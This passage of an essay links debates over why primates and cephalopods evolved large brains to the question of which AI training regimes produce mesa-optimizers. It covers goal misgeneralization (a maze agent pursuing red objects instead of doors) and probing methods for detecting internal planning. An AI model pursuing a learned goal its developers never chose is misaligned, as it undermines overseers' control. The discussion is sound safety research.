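# Ecological and Social Selection Pressures in Animal Brain Evolution and in AI Training

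## Ecological and social explanations of large brains, and the question about AI training

Animals of the same body size can have brains of very different sizes, and biologists have two main explanations. The ecological intelligence hypothesis is that large brains evolved mainly to solve problems set by the non-social environment, such as finding and extracting food. The social intelligence hypothesis, whose best-known version is the social brain hypothesis, is that large brains evolved mainly to deal with other members of the species, including rivals, allies, mates and kin. The two sides disagree about which selection pressures mattered most. Selection pressures are features of an environment that make some traits more successful than others.

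Outside pressures also shape artificial neural networks. Developers choose a training regime, which consists of data or simulated environments, an objective, and a learning algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters until it scores well. Some trained networks seem to have little more than a large set of habits that work well. Others represent possible next actions and use those representations to choose what to do. AI safety researchers want to predict which regimes produce which kind of network, because a network that searches for ways to reach a goal may be pursuing one its developers never chose. Biologists have argued about a similar question for some sixty years, so their evidence may help.

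### What a large brain is for

Ecological and social explanations of large brains both start from the brain's high energy use. According to Dunbar's *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998), the adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of energy intake. An organ that uses so much energy should grow larger over evolution only where the benefit outweighs the extra energy required, and the two explanations differ on what that benefit was.

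The social explanation goes back at least to 1966, when the lemur researcher Alison Jolly published a paper in *Science*. According to her obituary in *The Scientist*, Jolly proposed that primates' social behaviour was as important to the development of intelligence as tool making and hunting. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey arrived at a similar view and added a postscript referring readers to Jolly.

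Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, was puzzled that apes reason impressively in the laboratory but hardly seem to need to in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they led the simplest life of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food and few predators. If natural selection reduces abilities that animals don't use, apes must use their intellect for something he had missed. He doubted that it was practical invention. Chimpanzees fish termites out of their mounds with sticks, but a researcher who tried it could not reason out which stick to use or where to poke it, and learned best by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Such skills require knowledge, which an animal can pick up by trial and error or by imitation.

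Humphrey thought that living in a group is harder. Each animal gains from keeping the group together and also from outmanoeuvring the others, who respond in turn. He compared this to chess, where a player has to think ahead about the replies each move might provoke. He also thought that selection for cunning would reinforce itself, because an animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so any heritable gain spreads and raises the standard that the next generation has to meet. He called this an evolutionary "ratchet" and guessed that it would stop when settling social arguments took more time than the animals could spare.

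The first ecological accounts rested on comparisons between species. Clutton-Brock and Harvey (1980), in *Primates, brains and ecology*, compared relative brain size, which is brain size adjusted for body size. Within primate families, leaf-eaters had smaller brains relative to body size than fruit-eaters. Relative brain size also varied with home range size, and possibly with breeding system.

Milton (1981), in *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus*, proposed that memory saves monkeys energy when they look for food. Food plants in a tropical forest are scattered, but they fruit and put out leaves in places and at times that an animal can learn, so a monkey that remembers them can go straight to its food instead of searching at random. Her test case was a comparison of howler and spider monkeys in Panama, which she described again in Scientific American's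 *Diet and Primate Evolution*. The two are about the same size, but the spider monkey's brain weighs about twice as much. Howlers rely heavily on young leaves and use one or perhaps two large fruiting trees a day, while spider monkeys live mostly on ripe fruit and often visit five, ten or more trees.

A comparison of two species is weak evidence by itself, and differences in diet quality complicate this one. Fruit is richer in energy than leaves, so a fruit-eater can support a bigger brain whatever it uses the brain for. DeCasien, who studies primate brain evolution, told Smithsonian Magazine that a better diet makes a larger brain possible but doesn't explain why one would be an advantage. The ecological explanation therefore also needs Milton's claim that fruit is hard to find. Her account is also partly social. She thought that living in a stable group helped animals pass on knowledge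 of food plants to their kin. She also thought that spider monkeys, which split into small, changing parties to forage, needed to recognize one another and understand calls about food.

Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, tested the ecological and social explanations against each other. Under the ecological explanations, brain measures should rise with the share of fruit in the diet, range size, or the difficulty of extracting food, while under the social explanation they should rise with group size, which Dunbar admitted was a crude index of social complexity. He reported that group size correlated with the relative volume of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain associated with reasoning, and that the ecological variables did not. He interpreted this to mean that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of at once.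 Stout (2018), in *Human Brain Evolution*, credits this use of comparative methods with making the social brain hypothesis the consensus view, though later studies have disputed the correlations. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, write that virtually all the research on the subject is correlational.

The ecological and social explanations involve different uses of the brain, which matters when applying them to AI training. In Milton's explanation, monkeys need a good memory. Dunbar's also relies partly on memory, because the animals have to keep track of relationships within their group. Only Humphrey's explicitly requires lookahead. A selection pressure that enlarges brains by rewarding memory would be a poor guide to which neural networks learn to search.

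### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms used here for the question about AI training. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, fits this definition because it searches through settings of the network's parameters. It is called the base optimizer, the process that shapes a system from outside. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that is itself an optimizer. Many trained networks are not mesa-optimizers. An image classifier, for example, labels pictures accurately without searching for anything. It works because training searched for suitable parameters, just as a bottle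 cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would.

In the standard example, natural selection is the base optimizer and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer with a different objective. Roughly speaking, natural selection favors organisms that are better at passing on their genes. Plants grow and respond by rules that selection has tuned over many generations. Humans have such rules too, but their brains also search through plans that none of their ancestors tried and judge those plans by their own goals, which lead some people to decide not to have children.

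The same gap could arise in a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, in a training set where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to head for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of the door. They offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy", and one obvious objection to it is that natural selection acts on DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly.

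### Which tasks favour search

A learned model can do some tasks well without searching. For example, a short list of rules is enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Hubinger and colleagues remark that survival on the savanna "did seem to benefit from mesa-optimization", but they do not discuss why, and biologists' accounts of the savanna differ. Milton points to food, which became harder to get as the forests shrank and the seasons became more pronounced. Humphrey thought that technical knowledge became useful there, that children therefore needed longer schooling, and that the society that grew up around this schooling placed the main demands on the intellect.

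Hubinger and colleagues' main argument, under the heading of better generalization through search, concerns how optimization is divided between training and the network itself. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Reaching a given standard of performance takes a minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by tuning good responses into the network, or the network can supply them when it acts, by searching for a good action in the situation it faces.

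Suppose an environment comes in *N* different versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let *P* be the bits available to the base optimizer, *x* the bits that the trained model applies for itself in each version, and *f*(*x*) the cost to the base optimizer of producing a model that can do so. Whatever remains of *P* after that cost has to be shared among all *N* versions, while the model can spend the whole of *x* on the version in front of it. The best choice of *x* is then

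$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

As an invented example, suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and producing a model that can apply 10 bits of search takes 500 of them. With five versions, a network made only of tuned habits gets 200 bits per version, while the searching network gets 110 (100 from tuning and 10 from search). With a hundred versions, the habit-only network gets 10 bits per version and the searching network gets 15 (5 from tuning and 10 from search). The searching network does better once *N* is larger than *f*(*x*)/*x*, which here is 50.

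Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that a searching model takes the same effort to produce however varied the environment is, and that tuning for one version of the environment doesn't help with another. The second assumption is clearly too strong for most real environments, where tuning for one version does help with others, so the effective *N* is smaller than a count of levels would suggest. They also concede that *N* is vague, since people can divide an environment into versions more or less finely.

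Their second reason for expecting search is compression. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than the full list of turns for one very long maze. A strong enough bias towards short descriptions could therefore produce a mesa-optimizer from a single maze. The third reason is the presence of humans, either in the environment or as the source of the data. Humans often act as optimizers, so a model that has to predict them may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could then reuse for itself. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mostly about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, but a commenter on the forum version of their work pointed out that a predictor trained on sufficiently diverse data might also become a mesa-optimizer. If narrow tasks give systems less reason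 to search, restricting each system's task is one way to make mesa-optimizers less likely.

Two training regimes that exert the same pressure could still produce different networks, because the result also depends on the network's architecture and the learning algorithm. A network with memory can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, so a search can continue until it finishes. A penalty on computing time instead favours habits worked out in advance. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

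The argument from variety is a loose machine counterpart of the ecological hypothesis, and the argument from human modelling is a loose counterpart of the social one. In the toy model, variety favours search only when most situations are new. Milton's forest is varied, but the same trees fruit in the same places, so an animal can store what it needs to know. The formula also has no term for rivals who adapt. Humphrey's ratchet would in effect make *N* grow during training, because each improvement by one player would create situations that the others had not met.

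### Four questions about a training regime

Labels such as "social" and "ecological" are too coarse to sort training regimes by. Four more specific questions do better.

1. What varies between episodes? An episode is one run through a task. A network that always meets the same maze can memorize it, while one that meets a new maze each time needs some method that carries over.
2. Does anything in the environment adapt to the learner? Mazes do not get harder because an agent has become good at them, unless somebody arranges it. An opponent that is learning at the same time does get harder to beat.
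3. Do the identity and past conduct of other agents matter? Chess has an adversary and a decision tree, but a player can choose a good move from the position on the board without knowing who is sitting opposite. A monkey deciding whether to join a fight needs to know who the fighters are and who usually backs them. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, can therefore supply the lookahead that Humphrey described and none of the relationships that Dunbar counted.
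4. Did anyone measure internal planning, or only skilled behaviour?

Humphrey came close to asking the second question himself. He wanted a laboratory test of social skill in which the subject could reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that kept changing, partly because of what it had just done. He thought the subject's partner did not have to be alive, and that a computer-controlled machine might do.

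### Evidence of planning inside a network

Internal planning is computation inside a network that represents future actions or their results and uses them to choose what to do now. Playing a game well is weak evidence of planning, because different computations can produce the same moves. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives the example of an agent at a junction. An observer can see which way it turns but not whether it considered the other way. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that while a rat was at a decision point, activity in its hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, swept ahead along the alternative paths. Planning is easier to study in an artificial network in one respect, because researchers can read and overwrite every internal value.

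Researchers usually begin with decoding, in which they train a probe, a small model that is trained to predict what the network will do later from its current internal activity. According to a checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), the probe should clearly beat a suitable baseline and predict several steps ahead. Success shows little more than that the network's activity contains information about its later behavior. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output far in advance, but nobody would say that the model was planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that information about the future may be in the network only because it is useful for the current prediction.

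So the next step is to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes with it. If a probe indicates that an agent is about to go left around an obstacle, the researcher rewrites that part of the network's internal state to mean "right" and watches where the agent goes. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes probing and then intervening as a two-step recipe, which other researchers had already used on a chess network and a puzzle-solving agent. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses "planning-compatible representations" for what a probe finds and "causally active planning sites" for places where an intervention alters the output. Intervention gives much stronger evidence than probing, although a clumsy intervention can disturb more than the plan it was aimed at.

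Researchers can also give the network extra computation before it acts. A search can use the extra time to examine more options or repair a bad one, but a lookup table gains nothing from it. Improvement with more time therefore suggests search, but does not establish it on its own, because other calculations that work by repeated refinement also improve with time.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had not built in any planning procedure. The researchers decoded plans from the agent's internal state, changed its behavior by altering those plans, and found that the plans appeared in training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation. This is strong evidence of internal planning, but it does not prove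 that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, because the definition also requires an objective, represented inside the network, by which the agent scores its options. Hubinger and colleagues had warned in 2019 that it would be hard to establish whether any given model was a mesa-optimizer, partly because nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

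## Diet, group size and brain size in primates

Most of the evidence on whether diet or group size drove the growth of primate brains comes from comparing species rather than from experiments, and the comparisons disagree. Dunbar's 1992 comparison favoured group size, and a much larger one in 2017 favoured diet. Later comparisons have supported both explanations or neither, sometimes using largely the same data. The disagreement is partly due to the statistical method that most of these studies now use.

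### How phylogenetic regression works

Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so comparisons between species need to allow for body size. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, plotted brain size against female body weight for 40 primate species on logarithmic scales and fitted a line with a slope of 0.667. At that slope, a species twice as heavy as another should have a brain about 59 percent larger. If eating fruit is associated with a larger brain for a given body weight, fruit-eaters should tend to lie above the line.

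To estimate the effect of diet on brain size, researchers now usually put diet and body weight into a single regression, so that the diet coefficient compares species of the same body weight. Another method is to fit a line relating brain size to body size, then compare each species' distance from that line with its diet. This misestimates the effect of diet when diet and body size are correlated, because fitting the line first attributes some of that effect to body size.

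Ordinary regression also treats every species as a separate piece of evidence. The several species of howler monkey all eat a lot of leaves and have small brains for their size, and they probably inherited both traits from one ancestor that had switched to leaves. A regression with one row for each howler species counts that single switch several times.

Phylogenetic regression uses the primate family tree to correct for this. The common version assumes that whatever the predictors fail to explain has drifted at random along the branches. Two species drift together until their lineages split and separately afterwards, so species with a long shared history should have similar leftovers. For species *i*,

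$$\log(\text{brain}_i) = a + b\log(\text{body}_i) + cX_i + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(e_i, e_j) = \lambda\,\frac{t_{ij}}{T}$$

where *X* is the predictor of interest, such as the percentage of fruit in the diet, and *e* is the unexplained part. The time for which species *i* and *j* shared a lineage is *t*<sub>ij</sub>, and *T* is the age of the whole tree. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, worked with a tree that goes back 73 million years. On that tree, two species that parted 5 million years ago share 68 million years of history, and with λ = 1 their leftovers should have a correlation of about 0.93. If the two are alike, the second adds almost nothing to the first. If they differ, the difference is informative, because they have had little time to drift apart.

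The regression estimates λ from the data. When λ is zero, ancestry makes no difference and the method reduces to ordinary regression. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) reports values close to one for most of its primate models but zero for some models of the neocortex. Researchers usually report whether *c* is "significant", meaning that an estimate at least that far from zero would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the true value were zero.

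Body size accounted for 94 percent of the variation in brain size among the 40 species studied by Wartel and colleagues, and for about 80 percent among the 128 in the main analysis by Grabowski and colleagues. That leaves little variation for diet, group size, life span and other factors to explain. These factors are also correlated with one another, so their separate effects are hard to estimate from only a few dozen species.

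### From group size to diet

Dunbar's 1992 comparison of 38 genera did not correct for shared ancestry. It used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien (2017) recalls that as an undergraduate she found his evidence linking group size to brain size convincing. She later had doubts because of conflicting findings about mating systems. One research team had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another in species where several males and several females live and mate together. Both teams thought their result supported the social brain hypothesis.

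In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) then ran phylogenetic regressions on more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). They sorted diets into leaves, fruit, a mixture of the two, and omnivory, and tested group size, social system and mating system as social measures. Diet predicted brain size, but none of the social measures did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size.

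The two studies measured different things, so this result did not directly reverse Dunbar's. Dunbar had compared the neocortex with the rest of the brain, while DeCasien and her colleagues compared whole-brain volume, measured from skulls, with body size. Both results could be true if fruit-eating goes with a larger brain overall and group living goes with a brain that has proportionately more neocortex. DeCasien's result did conflict with a 2007 study in which Shultz and Dunbar had also linked group size to relative brain size.

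Powell, Isler and Barton published a third analysis in the same year, with 99 species. As Grabowski and colleagues summarize it, brain size varied with home range, diet, and whether a species is active by day or by night. Powell's team also found that the results changed when they took the predictor values from a different published source, even though they kept the species, brain data, family tree, statistical method and list of predictors the same. A species' "typical" diet or group size is an average over whichever populations researchers have studied, so two careful compilations can disagree about the same species.

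### Sixty-three models

Wartel and colleagues measured how unstable such results are. They chose six common predictors: female group size, male group size, age at female sexual maturity, life span, the rate of reported innovations, and the percentage of fruit in the diet. Six predictors form 2<sup>6</sup> − 1 = 63 non-empty combinations, and each predictor appears in 32 of them. They ran a regression for each combination twice, once with whole-brain size as the outcome and once with neocortex size, and included female body weight in every model. The table gives the number of models, out of 32, in which each predictor failed to reach significance.

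| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 6 | 32 |
| Female group size | 28 | 0 |
| Male group size | 30 | 32 |
| Life span | 6 | 26 |
| Age at female sexual maturity | 30 | 21 |
| Innovation rate | 32 | 32 |

A researcher who ran only one of these models could have reported almost any result in good faith. Researchers usually choose between models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra predictors. For the whole brain, fruit and female group size were both significant in the best-scoring model, although female group size was significant in only four of the 32 models. Wartel and colleagues remark that they could have supported any hypothesis they liked, and they conclude that the data give no reason to single out any of those they tested as the main explanation.

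Their counts are more orderly than that conclusion suggests. With the whole brain as the outcome, the p-value for fruit never rose above 0.061, so fruit only narrowly missed significance in the six models where it fell short, while the p-value for female group size ranged from 0.017 to 0.540. With the neocortex as the outcome, the p-value for female group size never rose above 0.015, and the p-value for fruit never fell below 0.138. For these two predictors, the choice of brain measure mattered more than which other predictors were in the model. This also fits the earlier difference between Dunbar's neocortex result and DeCasien's whole-brain result.

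The 32 significant results come from models of the same 40 species, so they are evidence of one pattern rather than 32 independent confirmations. Wartel and colleagues add that biologists have tested many variables against primate brain size, and some will correlate with it by chance.

Their case is stronger where they changed the data. Most studies rely on one of two collections of brain measurements, one taken from brain tissue and the other from the insides of skulls. When the three researchers repeated DeCasien's analysis with her skull data but more complete data on diet and group size, neither predictor was significant. When they kept her predictors and switched to tissue data, group size became significant and diet did not, the opposite of what she had reported. They also retested earlier work by Lindenfors, one of the three. In 2007 he and two colleagues had linked several brain structures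 to the number of males in a group, but those links disappeared when the team pooled more data. The 2007 study had also linked the number of females to the neocortex, and *Male and female brain evolution is subject to contrasting selection pressures in primates* (2007) highlighted that result.

"Dunbar's number", the often-quoted figure of 150 for the natural size of a human group, comes from extending the trend line for other primates to the human neocortex. With more data and a correction for shared ancestry, the estimate fell to 22. The 95 percent prediction interval, the range that should contain the value for a single new species, ran from 0.000001 to about 310 million people. Part of that width comes from calculating in logarithms and converting back, and the calculation did not use humans' own position in the family tree. But an interval covering fourteen orders of magnitude means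 that the primate line cannot predict human group size. In the same paper, group size and neocortex size were still correlated among other primates in every model.

### Allowing for slow adaptation

Grabowski and colleagues think that the standard regression is the wrong tool for this job. It compares each species' brain with its present way of life, as though brains adjusted at once. A lineage that took to leaves recently gets the same treatment as one that has eaten them for 20 million years. Their alternative has brain size moving gradually towards whatever value suits the species' circumstances:

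$$dy = -\alpha\,(y - \theta)\,dt + b\,dx + \sigma\,dB$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of brain size and θ is its best value for a given diet and social life. The pull towards θ grows with the distance between *y* and θ, and α sets how fast it acts. The term *b dx* is the immediate effect of a change in body size, and σ *dB* is random drift. The time needed to cover half the distance to θ is ln 2/α. The researchers first reconstructed when each lineage changed its diet or mating system, so that the model could account for how long each species had kept its current diet or mating system.

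They tested combinations of predictors on 128 species. The best model included diet (specialized leaf-eaters against all other species), mating system and group size. They report in the text that this model explains 31 percent of the variance left after accounting for body size. Their results table lists 34.9 percent, which agrees better with the rise in total variance explained from 80 to 87 percent. Either figure is about a third of the 20 percent that body size leaves unexplained. The estimated half-life was 2.6 times the age of the tree, or about 190 million years, with a lower limit of about 31 million years and no upper limit. If that is right, most primate brains are far from their optimal size, and comparing brains with present diets will miss a good deal.

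The social effect on brain size came from mating systems. A change from males who mate with several females living apart to groups where both sexes have several partners was associated with a large increase, enough to make brains about three times as large for the same body size over the whole span of the evolutionary tree. Group size, the measure on which Dunbar based his case, had a slightly negative effect. Doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7 percent over the same span. That effect seems to come entirely from the strepsirrhines, the branch that includes the lemurs. The study therefore supports a social explanation, but not the use of group size as a measure of the social pressures involved. The mating-system result also depends on which other variables are in the model. Among monkeys and apes, single-male harems were associated with the fastest brain growth when the model included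 diet, but multi-male groups ranked above harems when it did not.

Eating leaves was associated with smaller brains, although the estimates are imprecise. In species in which both sexes have several partners, a switch to eating leaves lowered the trend by an estimated 0.67, with a standard error of 0.54.

Grabowski and colleagues suggest that leaf-eaters have smaller brains because the large gut needed to digest leaves uses energy that could otherwise support brain tissue. The link they found between diet and brain size may therefore reflect a limit on energy rather than the mental difficulty of finding fruit.

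The mix of causes also differed among primate groups. The best model for strepsirrhines excluded diet, while diet and mating system together explained 93 percent of the remaining variance in the monkeys of the Americas. The 93 percent figure needs caution because the model sorted only 32 species into six categories. A year earlier, Chambers and colleagues had used the standard method on 83 species and found similarly mixed results, with diet the more consistent predictor in primates and some evidence for sociality too.

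### Two regions of the prefrontal cortex

Eating fruit would correlate with brain size whether the extra tissue stored the positions of trees or planned routes between them. Researchers can be more specific by measuring parts of the brain whose functions laboratory work has established. Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, using scans of 31 brains from 16 species. They measured the frontal pole, which laboratory studies connect with metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and planning. They expected the frontal pole to matter for both foraging and social life, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to matter for foraging.

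Of eleven ecological and social variables, daily travel distance and population density, combined with body mass, best explained the sizes of the frontal pole, the dorsolateral region and the whole brain. Travel distance was a proxy for the difficulty of foraging, and population density for the difficulty of social life. Travel distance was significant for all three. Population density was significant for the whole brain and for the frontal pole (p = 0.022), but fell just short of significance for the dorsolateral region (p = 0.067).

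With so few species, a single unusual one can produce a significant result. Bouret and colleagues therefore repeated each analysis 16 times, leaving out a different species each time. Travel distance remained significant in all but one of the 16 runs for each brain measure. Population density was not significant in three runs for the frontal pole and four for the whole brain. For the dorsolateral region, population density was significant in only two runs.

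This makes the link with travel fairly robust within the sample. The contrast between the two regions is much less secure. The effect of population density was just inside the significance threshold for one region and just outside it for the other, but the standardized effects were 0.38 and 0.30, which may differ little. Both regions also correlated with whole-brain volume at 0.99, and when the researchers added whole-brain volume to the regressions, every other effect disappeared. They defend using absolute volumes by arguing that a larger region has more neurons for its job, regardless of the rest of the brain. Even so, the study cannot show that long journeys enlarged the regions used for planning more than the brain as a whole. Population density is also a doubtful proxy for social difficulty, since animals can live close together and rarely interact.

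### Dunbar and Shultz's defence

Defenders of the social brain hypothesis do not accept that diet explains primate brain size better than group size does. In their 2017 review, Dunbar and Shultz argue that their critics confuse selection pressures with constraints, the requirements a species must meet to have a large brain. A species that evolves a large brain for social reasons will also need richer food to fuel it, so the social brain hypothesis predicts a correlation between brain size and fruit-eating. They call it a category mistake to put a constraint and a selection pressure into one regression to see which better predicts brain size.

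They also object to the usual contrast between social and ecological causes. In their view, the original problem is ecological, usually predators. Primates solve it by living in groups, which break up unless their members can coordinate their days and tolerate one another. For example, animals that need to rest must sometimes move on with animals that need to feed. The large brain makes this possible. On this account, selection favoured self-control and the ability to manage relationships, and cleverness about food was a useful by-product.

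The distinction between causes and constraints is sound, and it somewhat weakens DeCasien's diet result. It does less to weaken her finding on group size. If group size drove brain size, the two should still be correlated after controlling for diet, and in her data they were not.

Dunbar and Shultz respond that primates fall into several "grades", sets of species in which brain size rises with group size at the same rate but from different starting levels. If one grade has larger brains at every group size and also tends to live in smaller groups, a single line fitted to all the species will be too flat and may even slope downward.

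Shultz and Dunbar also answer that the results depend on the brain measure. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022), they gathered 44 published analyses and sorted them by brain measure. Social measures correlated with the neocortex ratio in 6 of 6 tests but with relative brain size in only 7 of 15. Leaf-eating was associated with small relative brain size in 6 of 7. They argue that adding body size to the regression changes the question from which species have the most brain tissue for processing information to which have larger brains than their body size predicts. The answer to the second question depends heavily on how much brain tissue a species has the resources to grow. It is also unclear whether either quantity measures an ability such as planning.

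The synthesis accounts for much of the conflict between studies, and the counts from Wartel and colleagues are consistent with it. Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge that many of the 44 analyses reuse data from the same brains and that null results may have gone unreported. They also criticize DeCasien's diet data as inconsistent and at odds with other sources, so they used Powell's ecological data in their own analysis. In that analysis, body size, group size and fruit-eating best predicted whole-brain size, which is consistent with roles for both diet and social life.

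Some of the evidence linking social life to brain size comes from comparisons within a species. Certain frontal and temporal brain regions are larger in people and macaques with larger social networks. Differences in diet between species can't easily explain this pattern, but it may have little to do with evolution, because a busy social life could enlarge those regions during an animal's lifetime.

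### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) reanalysed 31 pairs of living species that other researchers had assembled in 1999. Comparing species in pairs is another way to deal with shared ancestry, since each pair contributes only the differences that arose after its two lineages split. When one species in a pair had a larger brain than the difference in body size would predict, it also tended to live in larger groups (r = 0.61) and eat more fruit (r = 0.42). Dunbar thinks fruit supplied the energy for larger brains and that they evolved because of group living. He also found larger differences in relative brain size in pairs in which one species spent more time on the ground, where predators are a greater danger.

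The group-size correlation supports Dunbar's view, though it comes from the same tissue measurements that had favoured group size before. Other parts of the paper are less convincing. To identify grades, Dunbar sorted the pairs into five clusters by their distance from a fitted line, then drew a separate line through each cluster with more than one member. The average fit improved greatly, but sorting points this way will produce parallel rows even where no real groups exist. He also tested six possible causal orders and found only one significant, in which group size drives brain size, which then drives body size. However, measurements of living species cannot establish which change came first, and elsewhere in the paper he concludes that body size usually changed before brain size.

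*Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (2025) used phylogenetic regression on 95 living and fossil primates and concluded that thumb length, a sign of skilled hands, is linked to brain size. Skilled hands help primates extract food, which would make this an ecological explanation, but controlling them also takes brain tissue unrelated to working out where to look for food.

Researchers can also test the animals directly instead of comparing brain sizes. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) compared macaque species with relaxed and strict social hierarchies. If social life shapes intelligence, these species might be expected to differ in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see or know. The species differed in temperament but had similar theory of mind.

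## Brain size in cephalopods, fish and carnivores

Ecological and social pressures are hard to separate in primates because they tend to occur together. When Shultz and Dunbar reduced primate behaviour to its main dimensions of variation, most of the social measures and most of the ecological ones fell on the same dimension. Other animals combine these pressures differently. Many octopuses live alone on a complicated seafloor, and one species of small fish in Lake Tanganyika lives in crowds at one site and in isolated pairs at another. Outside primates, the ecological and social hypotheses each have support in some animal groups and fail in others.

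### Large brains in solitary animals

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates relative to body size. The cephalopod and vertebrate lineages split more than 500 million years ago and evolved large brains independently. Most cephalopods are largely solitary, live short lives and die after breeding once, with little or no care for their young. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) found reports of cannibalism for 21 of its 79 species and hardly any information either way for the rest. If large brains evolved only to manage stable groups, these animals should not have them. Squid and cuttlefish do have some social problems to solve, though, because they signal to mates and rivals and sometimes deceive them.

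The predictions came from a mathematical model with three assumptions: larger brains need more energy, they hold more useful knowledge, and that knowledge helps an animal survive or breed. The simulated animals could learn by trial and error or from one another. Under most conditions they learned mainly by trial and error, and their brains could still grow if what they learned brought in enough food to support the extra tissue. Basava and colleagues call this the asocial brain hypothesis. The model treats a brain as a store of knowledge and has no separate term for planning.

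The researchers preregistered their predictions, putting them on public record before testing them. They predicted that brains would be larger in richer and more complex habitats, that larger-brained species would have a wider range of behaviours, and that age at maturity would have little or no link with brain size. They also predicted that the link with sociality would be weak, absent or negative, so only a clearly positive result could contradict that prediction. They later dropped two species because one source had left out part of the brain and another had measured a juvenile. They also gave up a combined score for behavioural complexity because its components did not vary together.

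The 79 species are all those with usable adult brain measurements, about a tenth of living cephalopods. The team classed each as living either in open water or on or near the seafloor. They counted a species as gregarious if it usually or always forms schools, and as solitary otherwise, even if it sometimes tolerates company. Their regressions allowed for shared ancestry and used the length of the mantle, the main part of the body, as the measure of body size. The estimates below are in standard deviations of brain size on a logarithmic scale. Given the model and the data, each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value.

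| Predictor | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious rather than solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| Number of prey types | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| Number of predator types | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| Number of foraging behaviours | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |
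| Number of defensive behaviours | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |

Species from the seafloor and from shallow water had larger brains, but gregarious species did not. Basava and colleagues describe the habitat effect, 0.58, as about two-thirds as large as the effect of body size, roughly 0.75. This comparison overstates the relative effect of habitat, because 0.58 is the whole difference between two groups of species, while 0.75 is the effect of one standard deviation of body length. A two-way category has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the comparable figure for habitat is at most 0.29.

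The result for sociality is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The interval includes modest positive effects. Schooling also occurs only in the branch containing squid and cuttlefish, and close relatives tend to share it, so the 79 species contain few independent changes in social life. Within that branch alone, the estimate was similar (−0.24). The 11 species that merely tolerate company, when analyzed separately, had the highest estimate of the three groups, though its interval just included zero.

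Species with more recorded ways of hunting or avoiding predators did not have larger brains, contrary to the prediction about behaviour. The counts are poor because researchers have never observed many of these species closely, and the better records of learning and memory cover only seven or eight species. Still, this was the prediction closest to the idea that large brains are for behaving flexibly.

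Basava and colleagues do not interpret the habitat result as causal. Complex habitats may have selected for larger brains, larger brains may have let animals move into such habitats, or some other trait may have evolved along with brain size and produced a spurious link. Shallow and seafloor habitats also tend to offer both more food and more complexity, which is the same difficulty that fruit poses in primates. Much of a cephalopod's brain is devoted to vision. In the cuttlefish *Sepia elegans*, the optic lobes make up about three-quarters of the volume that the researchers counted as brain. Selection for better eyesight in some habitats could therefore produce this result without any change in memory or planning.

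### Crowded and isolated fish of one species

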